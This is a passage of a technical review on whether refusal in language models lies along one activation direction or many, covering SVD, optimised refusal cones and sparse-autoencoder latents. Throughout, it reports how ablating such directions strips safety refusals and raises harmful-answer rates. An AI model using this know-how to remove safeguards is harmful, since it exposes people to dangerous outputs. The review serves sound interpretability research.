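The matrix $\mathbf{M}$ determines which directions count towards distance, and $L$ sets how quickly similarity falls off. A predictor $f$ then scores any activation by a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples, with weights fitted so that harmful prompts score near 1 and harmless ones near 0. At each of the $n$ training examples, the gradient $\nabla f$ points in the direction in which the score rises fastest. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) combines all these gradients into a new matrix,

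$$\mathbf{M}_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla f(\mathbf{x}_i)\,\nabla f(\mathbf{x}_i)^\top,$$

which replaces the old $\mathbf{M}$ in the similarity measure. After several rounds of fitting and replacing, the eigenvectors of $\mathbf{M}$ are the extracted directions, and their eigenvalues rank them by how much the score varies along each.

If $f$ were linear, its gradient would be the same everywhere, and $\mathbf{M}$ would have one direction. If $\mathbf{M}$ has more than one, the fitted boundary is therefore curved. This may be because several kinds of harmful prompt lie on different sides of the harmless ones, or because the activations of a single kind form a curve.

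The starting matrix limits how many directions can be returned. Every gradient of $f$ is a product of $\mathbf{M}$ with another vector, so the directions in each new matrix lie within the span of the previous one. Winninger points out that starting from one direction can only return one. To avoid this, he started with a probe direction plus the ten directions along which the activations vary most. By the same reasoning, that start can return at most 11 directions, all of them combinations of the original 11.

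Winninger then removed the extracted directions and measured the percentage of harmful requests the models answered. The table compares these percentages with those from removing the mean difference. All the models except Qwen2.5 are reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before replying.

| Model | No edit | Mean difference | RFM, 1 direction | RFM, 3 directions | RFM, 5 directions |
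|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 65 | 77 | 75 | 96 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20 | 80 | 73 | 72 | 94 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2 | 51 | 52 | 83 | 92 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0 | 7 | 20 | 62 | 73 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0 | 6 | 6 | 17 | 19 |

Winninger concludes that refusal in the larger reasoning models occupies several dimensions. The best evidence is the 8B row, where removing one direction had little effect, whichever method found it. Removing three had a much larger effect, and removing up to ten random directions had none. But in the 1.7B model, removing random directions alone raised the share of harmful answers from 22% to 45%, so general disruption accounts for part of the effect in that row.

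Even in the 8B model, the number of directions needed depends on the method. With three directions each, RFM produced harmful answers to 62% of requests, cones trained by gradient descent to 28%, and mean differences computed within topic clusters to 22%. Reaching half the requests took three directions with RFM and more than five with either of the other methods. In the 14B model, five directions fell far short of half with every method tested.

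Model size may not explain why the mean difference did not do better in Winninger's tests. Arditi and colleagues saw refusals fall after removing one direction from models of up to 72 billion parameters, though none were reasoning models. Winninger took directions from the end of the prompt, before the chain of thought, and a model's refusal may be determined during its reasoning. The mean difference might also have done better with a search over candidates like the one Arditi and colleagues used.

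Adding the directions supported the multi-dimensional view less well. In Qwen3 8B, the first direction made the model refuse harmless requests. The second did so for some requests but soon made the model produce nonsense, the third and fourth had almost no effect, and the fifth had none. Only the first clearly passes both the addition and ablation tests, and leaving it out made ablation much less effective. Winninger can't say whether the asymmetry reflects a fault in the code or the real shape of the subspace. He calls measuring refusal the main problem of the study, because changing the instructions given to the language model that judges replies can change the scores.

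### Singular vectors, and how many to keep

Some methods let the analyst choose the number of directions. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) starts from a table of activation differences and extracts $k$ directions in one of three ways. One of them, K-means, sorts the differences into $k$ groups and returns the centre of each. With $k=1$, the only centre is the average of all the differences, so the paper treats the usual averaged direction as K-means with $k=1$. On this description, the method returns a single direction because the analyst sets $k$ to 1.

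Singular value decomposition (SVD) is another of the three. It takes a set of difference vectors $\mathbf{d}_1,\dots,\mathbf{d}_n$ and finds the direction that captures most of their squared length, then the best direction perpendicular to it, and so on. For a unit vector $\mathbf{u}$, the amount captured is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i)^2 = (\mathbf{u}\cdot\bar{\mathbf{d}})^2 + \mathbf{u}^\top\mathbf{C}\,\mathbf{u},$$

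where $\bar{\mathbf{d}}$ is the average of the differences and $\mathbf{C}$ is their covariance. When the average is long compared with the spread, the first singular vector points almost along the average. If the analyst centres the data by subtracting the average first, only the spread remains.

Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, used SVD to study what safety training changes in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. For each of 200 harmful requests, Nakamura subtracted the base model's activation from the chat model's. Nakamura then computed the effective rank, which is the number of singular vectors needed to capture 95% of the total squared length of these differences.

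Chat models normally receive requests inside a chat template, fixed formatting that base models never see in training. If only the chat model gets the template, the comparison mixes the effect of training with the effect of formatting, so Nakamura gave both models the template. A further version, the difference-in-differences, also subtracts the average change on 200 harmless questions, which removes the effects of training that harmless and harmful prompts share.

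The table gives the number of directions under each treatment, averaged over layers. The first and last rows follow from ratios that Nakamura published.

| How the differences are formed | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template for the chat model only | 46 | 34 | 34 |
| Template for both models | 12 | 17 | 16 |
| Template for both, then centred | 78 | 76 | 80 |
| Template for both, minus the average change on harmless questions | 41 | 43 | 59 |

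Every row uses the same models and harmful requests. Only the first row contains a mistake, which is the unmatched formatting. The other three rows are all reasonable, and their values for Llama are 12, 78 and 41.

Centring raises the count because it removes a large average that accounts for most of the 95%. Suppose the average shift accounts for 94% of the squared length and the remaining 6% is spread evenly over 100 other directions. Reaching 95% then takes 18 directions, the average plus 17 others. After centring, only the 6% remains, and reaching 95% of it takes 95 directions. Nakamura draws the same conclusion from the real data, that one average direction accounts for most of the concentration and the remainder is many-dimensional. The choice of 95% also matters, since a threshold of 90% would give a count of one before centring in this example.

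Nakamura found low counts for concepts unrelated to safety too, so twelve to seventeen directions out of more than 3,500 is not unusual. The contrasts between English and French and between questions and statements took up about 0.8% to 1% of the available dimensions, or roughly 30 to 40 directions. The change that training made on harmless questions took up 18 to 34 directions. Nakamura therefore treats low rank as a general property of concepts that models represent linearly, not as a mark of safety training.

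Nakamura's results on a small artificial network are another reason for caution. Nakamura trained versions of the network to obey a "safety" rule, spreading the change over more or fewer dimensions, and the effective rank correctly tracked the spread. But two versions with the same effective rank, about 40% of the dimensions, differed when Nakamura removed their leading directions. One still followed the rule perfectly after losing 80 of its 128 dimensions, while the other followed it only 10% of the time after losing 40.

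### Agreement that the subtraction helps to produce

Nakamura also compared the first singular vector with the difference-in-means direction from Arditi and colleagues. When both models had the template, the cosine similarities were low, between 0.18 and 0.39, because the first singular vector mostly captured a change common to harmful and harmless prompts. With the difference-in-differences, they rose to 0.77 for Llama, 0.86 for Gemma and 0.50 for Qwen. Nakamura describes this as recovering the refusal direction by another method.

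The two routes overlap more than that suggests. Write $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ for an average activation, with labels for the model and the type of prompt. The average of the difference-in-differences vectors is

$$\bar{\mathbf{d}} = \big(\boldsymbol{\mu}^{\text{chat}}_{\text{harmful}}-\boldsymbol{\mu}^{\text{base}}_{\text{harmful}}\big)-\big(\boldsymbol{\mu}^{\text{chat}}_{\text{harmless}}-\boldsymbol{\mu}^{\text{base}}_{\text{harmless}}\big),$$

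and rearranging the four terms gives

$$\bar{\mathbf{d}} = \mathbf{r}_{\text{chat}} - \mathbf{r}_{\text{base}},$$

the chat model's mean difference minus the base model's. The first singular vector leans towards this average, and the average contains the vector that Nakamura compares it with. If $\mathbf{r}_{\text{base}}$ is perpendicular to $\mathbf{r}_{\text{chat}}$ and equally long, the cosine between $\bar{\mathbf{d}}$ and $\mathbf{r}_{\text{chat}}$ is 0.71. If it is half as long, the cosine is 0.89. The values for Llama and Gemma fall between these two, so the averages alone could account for them.

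The high cosines still show that chat training moved harmful prompts, relative to harmless ones, roughly along the later refusal direction, which was not guaranteed. If the base model had already separated harmful from harmless prompts just as the chat model does, the subtraction would have left nothing to recover. If the individual changes had varied widely around their average, the first singular vector could have pointed elsewhere. This may explain the lower cosine for Qwen, which also has the highest count in the last row of the table, as one would expect where the average dominates less. A comparison with the leading vector of the centred data would have been more independent, because centring removes the average that the two methods share.

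Nakamura's ablation tests used the singular vectors from the comparison with matched templates. Removing three of them cut refusals of harmful requests from 99% to 0% in Gemma, from 96% to 54% in Qwen and from 97% to 80% in Llama. Removing three random directions left refusals at 94% or more. One direction was enough in Gemma, but Qwen needed about ten, and Llama needed a block of about 20 removed from more of the network. Nakamura treats the number needed as a difference between model families.

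The order of removal could produce much of that difference. Singular vectors are ordered by how much of the activation change they capture, which need not match their effect on refusal. In Llama, removing the first one alone lowered refusals to 84%, the second had no such effect, and removing five left more refusals than removing three. Suppose one direction controls refusal and is an equal mixture of ten singular vectors. Removing each vector takes away a tenth of the direction's squared length, so all ten must be removed to eliminate it, although ablating the direction itself would take one step. A count of ten for Qwen is therefore compatible with a single controlling direction, and Arditi and colleagues suppressed refusals in earlier Qwen models with one vector.

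The count of one direction for Gemma has a different weakness. Gemma's leading vector has an average cosine of only 0.39 with the mean difference and mostly reflects a change that training made to the activations on all prompts. Removing it may therefore disrupt Gemma's replies in general. Nakamura measured refusal by searching for 15 keywords, which would not detect this disruption, and the check with a language-model judge covered only Llama. Random directions are a weak control for this problem because they carry little of the activations' variation, so removing them does little damage of any kind.

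The same lack of uniqueness appears in work on a model's weights instead of its activations. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar and colleagues, 2026) compares attribution methods, which rank the parts of a network by their contribution to a behaviour. Different methods installed refusal through largely separate sets of weights. The paper concludes that each set is sufficient for refusal and that none is the unique mechanism.

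## Directions learned by optimising the model's output

All the methods so far compute directions from activations and then test their effect on refusals. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, instead started with the effects a refusal direction should have and searched for vectors that produce them. They found many such vectors in each model, some perpendicular to one another, and concluded that several separate mechanisms drive refusal. But a model with a single mechanism could also contain many vectors that produce these effects.

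### Training a vector on its effects

The method, called refusal direction optimisation, starts from a random vector $\mathbf{r}$. It leaves the model's own parameters alone and adjusts the entries of $\mathbf{r}$ to meet three requirements. Adding the vector should make the model refuse harmless requests, ablating it should make the model answer harmful ones, and ablating it should leave the answers to harmless requests unchanged. Each requirement has a loss, a number that shrinks as the vector comes closer to meeting it, and training lowers a weighted sum of the three:

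$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{r}) = a\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{addition}}(\mathbf{r}) + b\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ablation}}(\mathbf{r}) + c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\mathbf{r}).$$

The first two losses measure how improbable the target replies are under the edited model, where the targets are refusals for harmless requests and answers for harmful ones. The third loss measures how far ablation shifts the model's predictions on harmless requests.

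Arditi and colleagues also selected their direction for its effects, but only from candidates computed by difference-in-means. In Qwen2.5-7B, Wollschläger and colleagues found only one such candidate that both caused refusals and had acceptably small side effects. This doesn't show that the model has only one refusal direction, because the result covers only those candidates, while optimisation can reach any direction in the space.

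Wollschläger and colleagues compared the mean-difference vector with an optimised one in seven models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. On JailbreakBench, ablating the mean difference produced harmful answers to between 53% and 80% of requests, depending on the model. Ablating the optimised vector gave a rate within 2.3 percentage points of this in every model, so optimisation offered almost no advantage on this measure.

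Ablating the optimised vector had smaller side effects than ablating the mean difference. Ablating the mean difference lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score on TruthfulQA, the test about common misconceptions, from 70.8 to 63.3, while ablating the optimised vector lowered it only to 67.9. Averaged over the seven models, the loss was 40% smaller with the optimised vector. Some of the damage that Arditi and colleagues saw on TruthfulQA was therefore avoidable and probably came from other information that lies along the mean difference.

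### From one vector to a cone

If two different vectors control refusal, the vectors between them may do so as well. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for whole regions of this kind, which they call concept cones. A cone of dimension $N$ has $N$ perpendicular basis vectors of length 1, and it contains every combination of them with non-negative weights:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i\,\mathbf{b}_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\}\setminus\{\mathbf{0}\}.$$

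With two basis vectors, the cone is a quarter of a plane, and with three it is the space inside the corner of a room. The weights must be non-negative because adding the reverse of a refusal direction lowers refusal.

Training applies the three losses to random samples from the cone and to the basis vectors, then makes the basis vectors perpendicular to each other again after each step. It includes the basis vectors explicitly because they form the cone's edges, where performance tends to worsen first.

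Wollschläger and colleagues tested a cone by drawing 256 directions from it, ablating each one separately and measuring how often the model answered harmful requests. They report cones of up to five dimensions in every model tested. But the worst directions in a cone became weaker as its dimension grew, so some directions in a five-dimensional cone control refusal much less well than others.

Larger models kept their performance better. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the worst cases declined fastest in the smallest models. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that a residual stream with more dimensions (5,120 in the 14B model, 1,536 in the 1.5B model) leaves room for more separate refusal directions. But 1,536 dimensions have room for far more than five perpendicular vectors, so if space is the limit, the model must use most of it for other things.

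In Gemma 2 2B, the worst results dropped sharply when the cone reached five dimensions. Wollschläger and colleagues found evidence of the same limit when they sampled several directions from a cone and counted only the most effective one for each prompt. The results improved as the cone grew to four dimensions and then levelled off, which the researchers attribute to the model not supporting a larger cone. The training procedure may instead have failed to find one.

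They also asked whether the directions in Gemma's four-dimensional cone have different effects. They made several attempts, each with a different direction from the cone, and compared these with the same number of attempts using one optimised vector and some randomness in the model's choice of words. With few attempts, the directions from the cone did better, so different directions succeed on different prompts, at least to some extent. With many attempts, the randomness mattered more than the choice of direction.

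### Why perpendicular directions can interact

Ablating a direction $\mathbf{v}$ does not immediately change the activation's projection on a perpendicular direction $\mathbf{r}$:

$$\mathbf{r}\cdot\big(\mathbf{x}-(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{v})\,\mathbf{v}\big) = \mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{x} \quad\text{if}\quad \mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{v}=0.$$

But the equation covers only one layer, and later layers compute new values from whatever reaches them.

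Suppose harmful prompts produce the activation (1, 0), the next layer copies the first entry into the second, giving (1, 1), and the model refuses when the second entry is large. If a researcher ablates the first entry, the next layer copies a 0 and the model does not refuse. The two axes are perpendicular, but they are two stages of one process, so finding both would not mean that the model had two ways to refuse.

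Wollschläger and colleagues found that perpendicular directions can interact in real models. They trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction and measured how strongly each appeared in the activations for 128 harmful requests. Ablating either direction changed how strongly the other appeared in later layers. Their perpendicular basis vectors could therefore be parts of one mechanism, so the researchers introduced a stricter condition to rule this out.

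Two directions $\boldsymbol{\lambda}$ and $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ have representational independence if ablating either leaves the other's expression unchanged in every layer. With $\mathbf{x}^{(l)}_{-\boldsymbol{\mu}}$ for the activation at layer $l$ when $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ has been ablated throughout, the condition is

$$\cos\big(\mathbf{x}^{(l)},\boldsymbol{\lambda}\big)=\cos\big(\mathbf{x}^{(l)}_{-\boldsymbol{\mu}},\boldsymbol{\lambda}\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(\mathbf{x}^{(l)},\boldsymbol{\mu}\big)=\cos\big(\mathbf{x}^{(l)}_{-\boldsymbol{\lambda}},\boldsymbol{\mu}\big)$$

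for every $l$. In the copying example, the two axes fail the condition, because ablating the first changes the second.

To find independent directions, Wollschläger and colleagues added a fourth loss that penalises changes in these cosines. The directions it finds satisfy the condition only approximately. The penalty also leaves out the last layers, because applying it near the output would restrict what the model can write. Two directions could therefore stay separate through most of the network and still feed into the same final step.

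The search found several directions that were approximately independent of the mean difference and of one another. Each was less effective than the ones before it, and ablating even the first produced harmful answers only about 36% of the time.

Wollschläger and colleagues then ablated the independent directions together in Gemma 2 2B. Each additional direction increased the share of harmful answers, though the gains were small after the fourth. Ablating four together produced a larger share than ablating the mean difference. Ablating mean-difference vectors from several layers together gave no similar increase. The researchers take this as evidence that the independent directions capture different aspects of refusal, while mean differences from different layers contain much the same information.

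### One readout, many directions

Optimisation might make a single refusal mechanism look like several. Suppose a hypothetical model has only one mechanism and refuses whenever the projection $\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{g}$ onto a single direction $\mathbf{g}$ is above some threshold. This argument is about what the tests can detect and is not a published finding about any model.

Adding a vector at greater strength can make up for poor alignment with $\mathbf{g}$, as it could with Joad and colleagues' directions. Half of all directions have a positive component along $\mathbf{g}$, so each of them raises refusal at some strength. In practice, a model produces nonsense if the addition is too large, which limits how poorly aligned a vector can be and still work.

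Several mutually perpendicular vectors can pass this test. Their squared cosines with $\mathbf{g}$ add up to at most 1, so up to four of them can have a cosine of 0.5, up to 11 can have a cosine of 0.3, and up to 100 can have a cosine of 0.1. The number that pass depends on how strong an addition the researcher allows, so addition can't show how many mechanisms the model has.

Ablation is a harder test because it allows no such adjustment. Ablating a vector whose cosine with $\mathbf{g}$ is 0.5 leaves 75% of a signal along $\mathbf{g}$ in place. The table shows the effect of dividing $\mathbf{g}$ equally among $n$ perpendicular vectors.

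| Number of perpendicular vectors | Cosine of each with g | Signal left after ablating one | Signal left after ablating all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.58 | 67% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 75% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.45 | 80% | 0% |

Removing part of the signal can still stop some refusals. If the signals for harmful prompts are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and the model refuses above 1, cutting each signal by 25% stops a third of the refusals. Each of the four vectors would then look like a weak refusal direction.

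The table also resembles the results for real cones. A cone built on these vectors has $\mathbf{g}$ at its centre and its weakest directions at its edges, which get weaker as the dimension grows. Wollschläger and colleagues saw the same decline in the worst cases, but performance in Gemma 2 2B fell sharply only at the fifth dimension, whereas the signal left in the table rises from the second. A threshold could hide the earlier losses.

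Vectors can be representationally independent and still contribute to a single readout. If later layers don't mix the four vectors, ablating one leaves the expression of the others almost unchanged, so they count as independent. Ablating one, two, three and then all four leaves 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% of the signal, so the effect grows with each vector, as it did in Gemma. To distinguish one readout from several, a researcher could search the span of the four vectors for a single direction whose ablation has as much effect as ablating all four. In the one-readout model, $\mathbf{g}$ is such a direction.

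Gemma's results are evidence against the simplest one-readout model, however, because four directions independent of the mean difference together outperformed it. If the mean difference had a cosine of 0.9 with $\mathbf{g}$, ablating it would remove 81% of the signal, and ablating everything perpendicular to it could remove at most the other 19%. The other directions could match it only if its cosine with $\mathbf{g}$ were at most 0.71. So either the mean difference captures at most half of the signal in Gemma, or the model has more than one readout.

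A third explanation is that the activations contain large components that have nothing to do with refusal. Ablating a unit vector $\mathbf{v}$ changes the projection on $\mathbf{g}$ to

$$\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{g} - (\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{v})(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{g}),$$

which depends on everything in the activation that lies along $\mathbf{v}$. Suppose harmful prompts have a projection of 1 on $\mathbf{g}$, harmless prompts have a projection of 0, and both have a projection of 1.73 on some unrelated perpendicular direction $\mathbf{u}$. The vector $\mathbf{v} = 0.5\,\mathbf{g} + 0.87\,\mathbf{u}$ has a cosine of only 0.5 with $\mathbf{g}$, but ablating it brings the harmful projection on $\mathbf{g}$ to about 0. The harmless projection falls to about −0.75, so the model still answers harmless requests.

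This vector would meet all three of Wollschläger and colleagues' requirements in a model with one readout. With enough unrelated components, several perpendicular vectors could also meet them. Optimisation readily finds such combinations because it selects vectors for their effects, whatever causes those effects. Ablation is therefore the stronger test, but it isn't a reliable way to count mechanisms either.

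### Evidence from circuits

Wollschläger and colleagues' experiments show that a vector that induces refusal when added does not always remove refusal when ablated. When they trained a vector in Llama 3 8B on only the addition and retain losses, ablating it produced harmful answers about 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for vectors trained for both addition and ablation. Training can therefore find vectors that cause refusal without capturing most of what the model relies on to refuse. In the Qwen2.5 models, nearly all directions in high-dimensional cones still induced refusal well when added, but many had become weak at removing it when ablated. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports a similar contrast between adding and ablating directions for different kinds of refusal.

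*What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) comes closest to testing the one-readout idea. The paper compares three refusal vectors for each of two models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. One vector was the mean difference, and the other two were trained, one on example replies and one on pairs of contrasting replies. The cosines between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42.

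Cosines this low are compatible with a common readout. If two vectors each have a cosine of 0.5 with $\mathbf{g}$ and otherwise have nothing in common, their cosine with each other is 0.25. For that cosine to be 0.10, each would need a cosine of about 0.32 with $\mathbf{g}$, and for it to be 0.42, each would need about 0.65.

Cheng and colleagues looked for each vector's circuit, the connections between parts of the network that carry its effect. They steered the model while resetting all connections outside a candidate circuit to their unsteered values. About a tenth of the connections recovered 85% of the mean difference's effect. The circuits for the three vectors overlapped by about 90% or more, and a circuit found with one vector also carried most of the effect of the others. Random circuits twice as large carried less than 10% of the effect.

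Three rather different vectors therefore act through largely the same circuit. We would expect this if there were one readout, and it shows that low cosines between refusal vectors aren't evidence of separate mechanisms. The comparison with random circuits shows that the choice of connections matters, but not that this circuit is specific to refusal. Cheng and colleagues studied only refusal, and a vector for formality might use many of the same connections. They also applied all three vectors at the same layer and only added or subtracted them.

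Their analysis of attention suggests how different vectors can have similar effects. An attention head determines which earlier tokens to draw on and what information to pass along from them. Fixing the selection of tokens at its unsteered pattern weakened steering by 9% on average, while fixing the information passed along weakened it by 64%. Steering therefore works mainly through what the heads pass along. In Gemma, one head turned all three vectors into an output associated with words such as "forbidding". Other heads produced output related to harm for only two of the vectors, so the three vectors don't work in exactly the same way.

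Cheng and colleagues could also set at least 85% of the vectors' entries to zero and keep most of the effect. The remaining entries overlapped between methods more than chance would predict. Much of the difference between the vectors seems to lie in entries that contribute little to refusal.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested a related prediction on traits such as politeness and sentiment. They added random perpendicular vectors to a steering vector and found little change in how strongly the texts showed the trait. But if the steering vector was long, as a mean difference can be, adding a random vector of length 1, as they did, would barely change its direction. The result fits the idea that many vectors have the same effect, but it is a weak test of that idea.

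OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B is a possible exception to the one-readout picture. Reblitz-Richardson estimated three directions in this reasoning model and tested them on refusals not used to estimate them. Ablating the direction from the end of the prompt turned 4% of the refusals into coherent answers, and ablating the one from the end of the chain of thought turned none. Ablating the third, averaged over the chain of thought, removed refusal in 88% of cases, but only by making the output incoherent. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal has no single-direction bottleneck in this model. That may be right, but none of the three directions came from a search that optimised for refusal while preserving coherent text. Refusal direction optimisation would better test whether a single effective direction exists.

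### What the researchers chose in advance

Researchers choose a cone's dimension before the search, so a search for five perpendicular vectors returns five, just as difference-in-means returns one direction. In *SOM Directions Are Better than One*, Piras, Mura and colleagues (2026) prove that difference-in-means is a special case of their method, which uses a self-organising map to represent the harmful prompts by several centres instead of one average.

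Choosing how many directions to learn doesn't guarantee that they will control refusal. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* reports that one direction is enough to suppress refusals that come from safety training, but that a five-dimensional subspace can't reliably control refusals in general contexts. Wollschläger and colleagues' five-dimensional cones do work on refusals of harmful requests, but this doesn't establish that there are five mechanisms or that the cones cover refusals for other reasons.

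The choice of training targets also matters. Wollschläger and colleagues generated theirs with the mean difference, ablating it to get answers to harmful requests and adding it to get refusals of harmless ones. They note that any effective way of producing such replies would work. But with their targets, the optimised vector learns to reproduce text that the mean difference had already produced, so the close agreement in how often the two vectors lead to harmful answers is less independent than it looks.

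Training compares only the model's output with the targets, so it doesn't force the vectors to resemble the mean difference. The independent directions show this, because they reproduce part of the mean difference's effect while barely changing its expression. Using the same targets for every direction may still hide differences between mechanisms. If one mechanism normally leads to a refusal that cites danger and another to a refusal that cites the model's rules, training both towards the same words would favour whatever they have in common. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that shared targets may limit how distinct the mechanisms they find can be, and suggest training on more varied replies. They also say that other, undiscovered regions may control refusal.

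Because training runs gave very different results, the researchers trained five candidates for each independent direction and kept the one with the lowest refusal score on validation prompts. Testing on JailbreakBench guards against candidates that did well by luck, but the published directions are still the best of five attempts rather than typical results.

Wollschläger and colleagues report that the independent directions did significantly better than random vectors, which rules out the possibility that ablating any direction would stop as many refusals. But random vectors are a weak baseline. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, ablating a random direction removes on average only 1/4,096, or about 0.02%, of the squared length of a signal along $\mathbf{g}$. Ablating a vector with a cosine of 0.5 with $\mathbf{g}$ removes 25%, so it would easily do better than a random vector, even in a model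 with one readout.

A more demanding control would run the same optimisation on a small network built so that refusal depends on exactly one direction. If the search still returned several effective and apparently independent directions, finding such directions in a chat model would not be evidence of several mechanisms. Running the optimisation for other behaviours in the same chat models would also help. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) already applies the definition of a cone to truthfulness, and a trivial behaviour such as writing in capitals would be as useful a comparison here as it was for iterative nullspace projection.

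## Refusal features found by sparse autoencoders

The methods discussed so far use labelled prompts or training targets to specify refusal in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns, without labels, to approximate a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers search the dictionary for directions connected with refusal only after training. They have found many, which seems to be evidence against a single refusal direction, although an SAE can also learn many directions for something the model represents with one.

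### Learning a dictionary without labels

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation $\mathbf{x}$ into a long list of numbers $z_1,\dots,z_m$, most of them zero, and the decoder uses these numbers to rebuild the activation:

$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j\,\mathbf{d}_j.$$

Each position $j$ in the list is a latent, and the vector $\mathbf{d}_j$ is its decoder direction. The function $\sigma$ sets values below a threshold to zero, and a latent "fires" when its value stays above zero. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce

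$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2 + \lambda\cdot(\text{number of latents that fire}).$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second adds $\lambda$ for every latent in use. The dictionary has many more latents than the activation has entries, so the decoder directions can't all be perpendicular.

In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the activations of Qwen3 chat models as they processed about nine billion tokens of educational web text. For the smallest model, they built dictionaries of roughly 16,000 and 65,000 latents and aimed for 80 or 160 latents firing at a time. The training used no labels for harmful texts or refusals.

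The dictionary therefore depends on the training text rather than on a contrast set. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) point out in *Steering LLMs?* that the reconstruction loss probably favours frequent topics. Refusals are presumably rare in educational web pages, so an SAE trained on them may represent refusal poorly and leave part of it in the reconstruction error, $\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. The researcher also chooses the size of the dictionary, so the number of latents is not a discovery about the model, and neither is the fact that difference-in-means returns a single vector.

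### Labels return when researchers choose latents

A trained SAE offers thousands of unnamed latents, and someone has to decide which ones concern refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* does this separately for each of its 11 categories of refused requests. With $f_j(R)$ for the share of refused prompts on which latent $j$ fires and $f_j(A)$ for the share of answered benign prompts on which it fires, the score is

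$$\Delta_j = f_j(R) - f_j(A),$$

and the highest-scoring latents become the category's refusal latents.

Computing the scores $\Delta_j$ is also difference-in-means, but in different coordinates. If a researcher replaces each activation with a list of ones and zeros recording which latents fired, the difference-in-means of these lists has the scores $\Delta_j$ as its entries.

The ranking also returns a top ten when the labels are arbitrary. Suppose 1,000 latents each fire independently on half of all prompts, and a researcher randomly splits 64 prompts into two groups of 32. Each score has a standard deviation of 0.125, and the ten highest scores will typically range from about 0.3 to 0.4. A researcher who saw only those ten latents might mistake them for a real pattern.

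Joad and colleagues kept only the harmful prompts that the model refused and the benign prompts that it answered. This removes the model's mistakes from the comparison, but in the safety categories the score still can't separate latents for danger from latents for refusal. The usual contrast set has the same problem.

*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), an early paper by O'Brien and colleagues, used a different rule for choosing latents. According to Joad and colleagues, it identified refusal features that could steer Phi-3, a small chat model from Microsoft. The paper by He and colleagues adopted the same rule. They took a harmful request with a written refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist", and measured how often and how strongly each latent fired on the words of the refusal.

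Here the label is the refusal text the researcher supplies. A latent can score well because it represents the decision to refuse, or because it represents apologies. He et al. report that the selected features steer Qwen3 models towards refusal, but they counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". A latent that only made the model apologise more would score well during selection and would also appear to steer the model towards refusal.

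### Ten latents, averaged into one vector

Joad and colleagues used existing SAEs for Gemma and Llama to test whether their refusal latents affect behaviour. For each category they took the ten highest-scoring latents, averaged their decoder directions, and added the result to the activations:

$$\mathbf{d}_{\text{SAE}} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\mathbf{d}_{j_k}.$$

The SAE has thousands of directions, but this step averages ten of them into one vector. If the ten are perpendicular and have length 1, the average has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with each. The test could succeed even if most of the ten latents did nothing, so it can't show how many of them matter.

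The table gives the range of refusal rates across categories in Gemma. "Danger" again means the seven safety and policy groups, and "other" means the four groups about inability or missing information. All the rates should start at 50%.

| Strength | Refusal of harmful prompts, danger | Refusal of harmful prompts, other | Refusal of harmless prompts, danger | Refusal of harmless prompts, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
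| Weakest | 60–69% | 54–61% | 44–50% | 48–52% |
| Middle | 72–89% | 58–77% | 49–71% | 55–59% |
| Strongest | 97–100% | 71–96% | 86–100% | 65–95% |

Joad and colleagues conclude that a small set of latents controls refusal in the same way as the mean-difference directions. The Gemma results partly support this, because refusal rises with strength for every category. But the categories differ considerably, and even at the strongest setting, the latents for unsupported requests bring the two rates only to 71% and 65%.

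The Llama results are harder to interpret. At the strongest setting, the latents for help with crimes make the model refuse 98% of harmless requests but only 59% of harmful ones. Harmless requests are refused more often than harmful ones in ten of the 11 categories. Joad and colleagues write that both rates rise steadily with strength, but for the latents from incomplete requests, refusal of harmful prompts falls from 97% to 77% as strength increases. The steering may have damaged the text so much that the classifier no longer recognised refusals. The SAE was also for Llama 3.1, while the paper's mean-difference experiments used Llama 3.

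As a control, the researchers steered with randomly chosen latents. They report much weaker effects that don't rise steadily with steering strength, but they give no figures. They also describe an ablation test that sets the refusal latents to zero and rebuilds the activation from the remaining latents, but they report no results for it. The published evidence shows that these latents can cause refusals when combined, but not that the model needs them to refuse.

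### Why the latents resemble the mean difference

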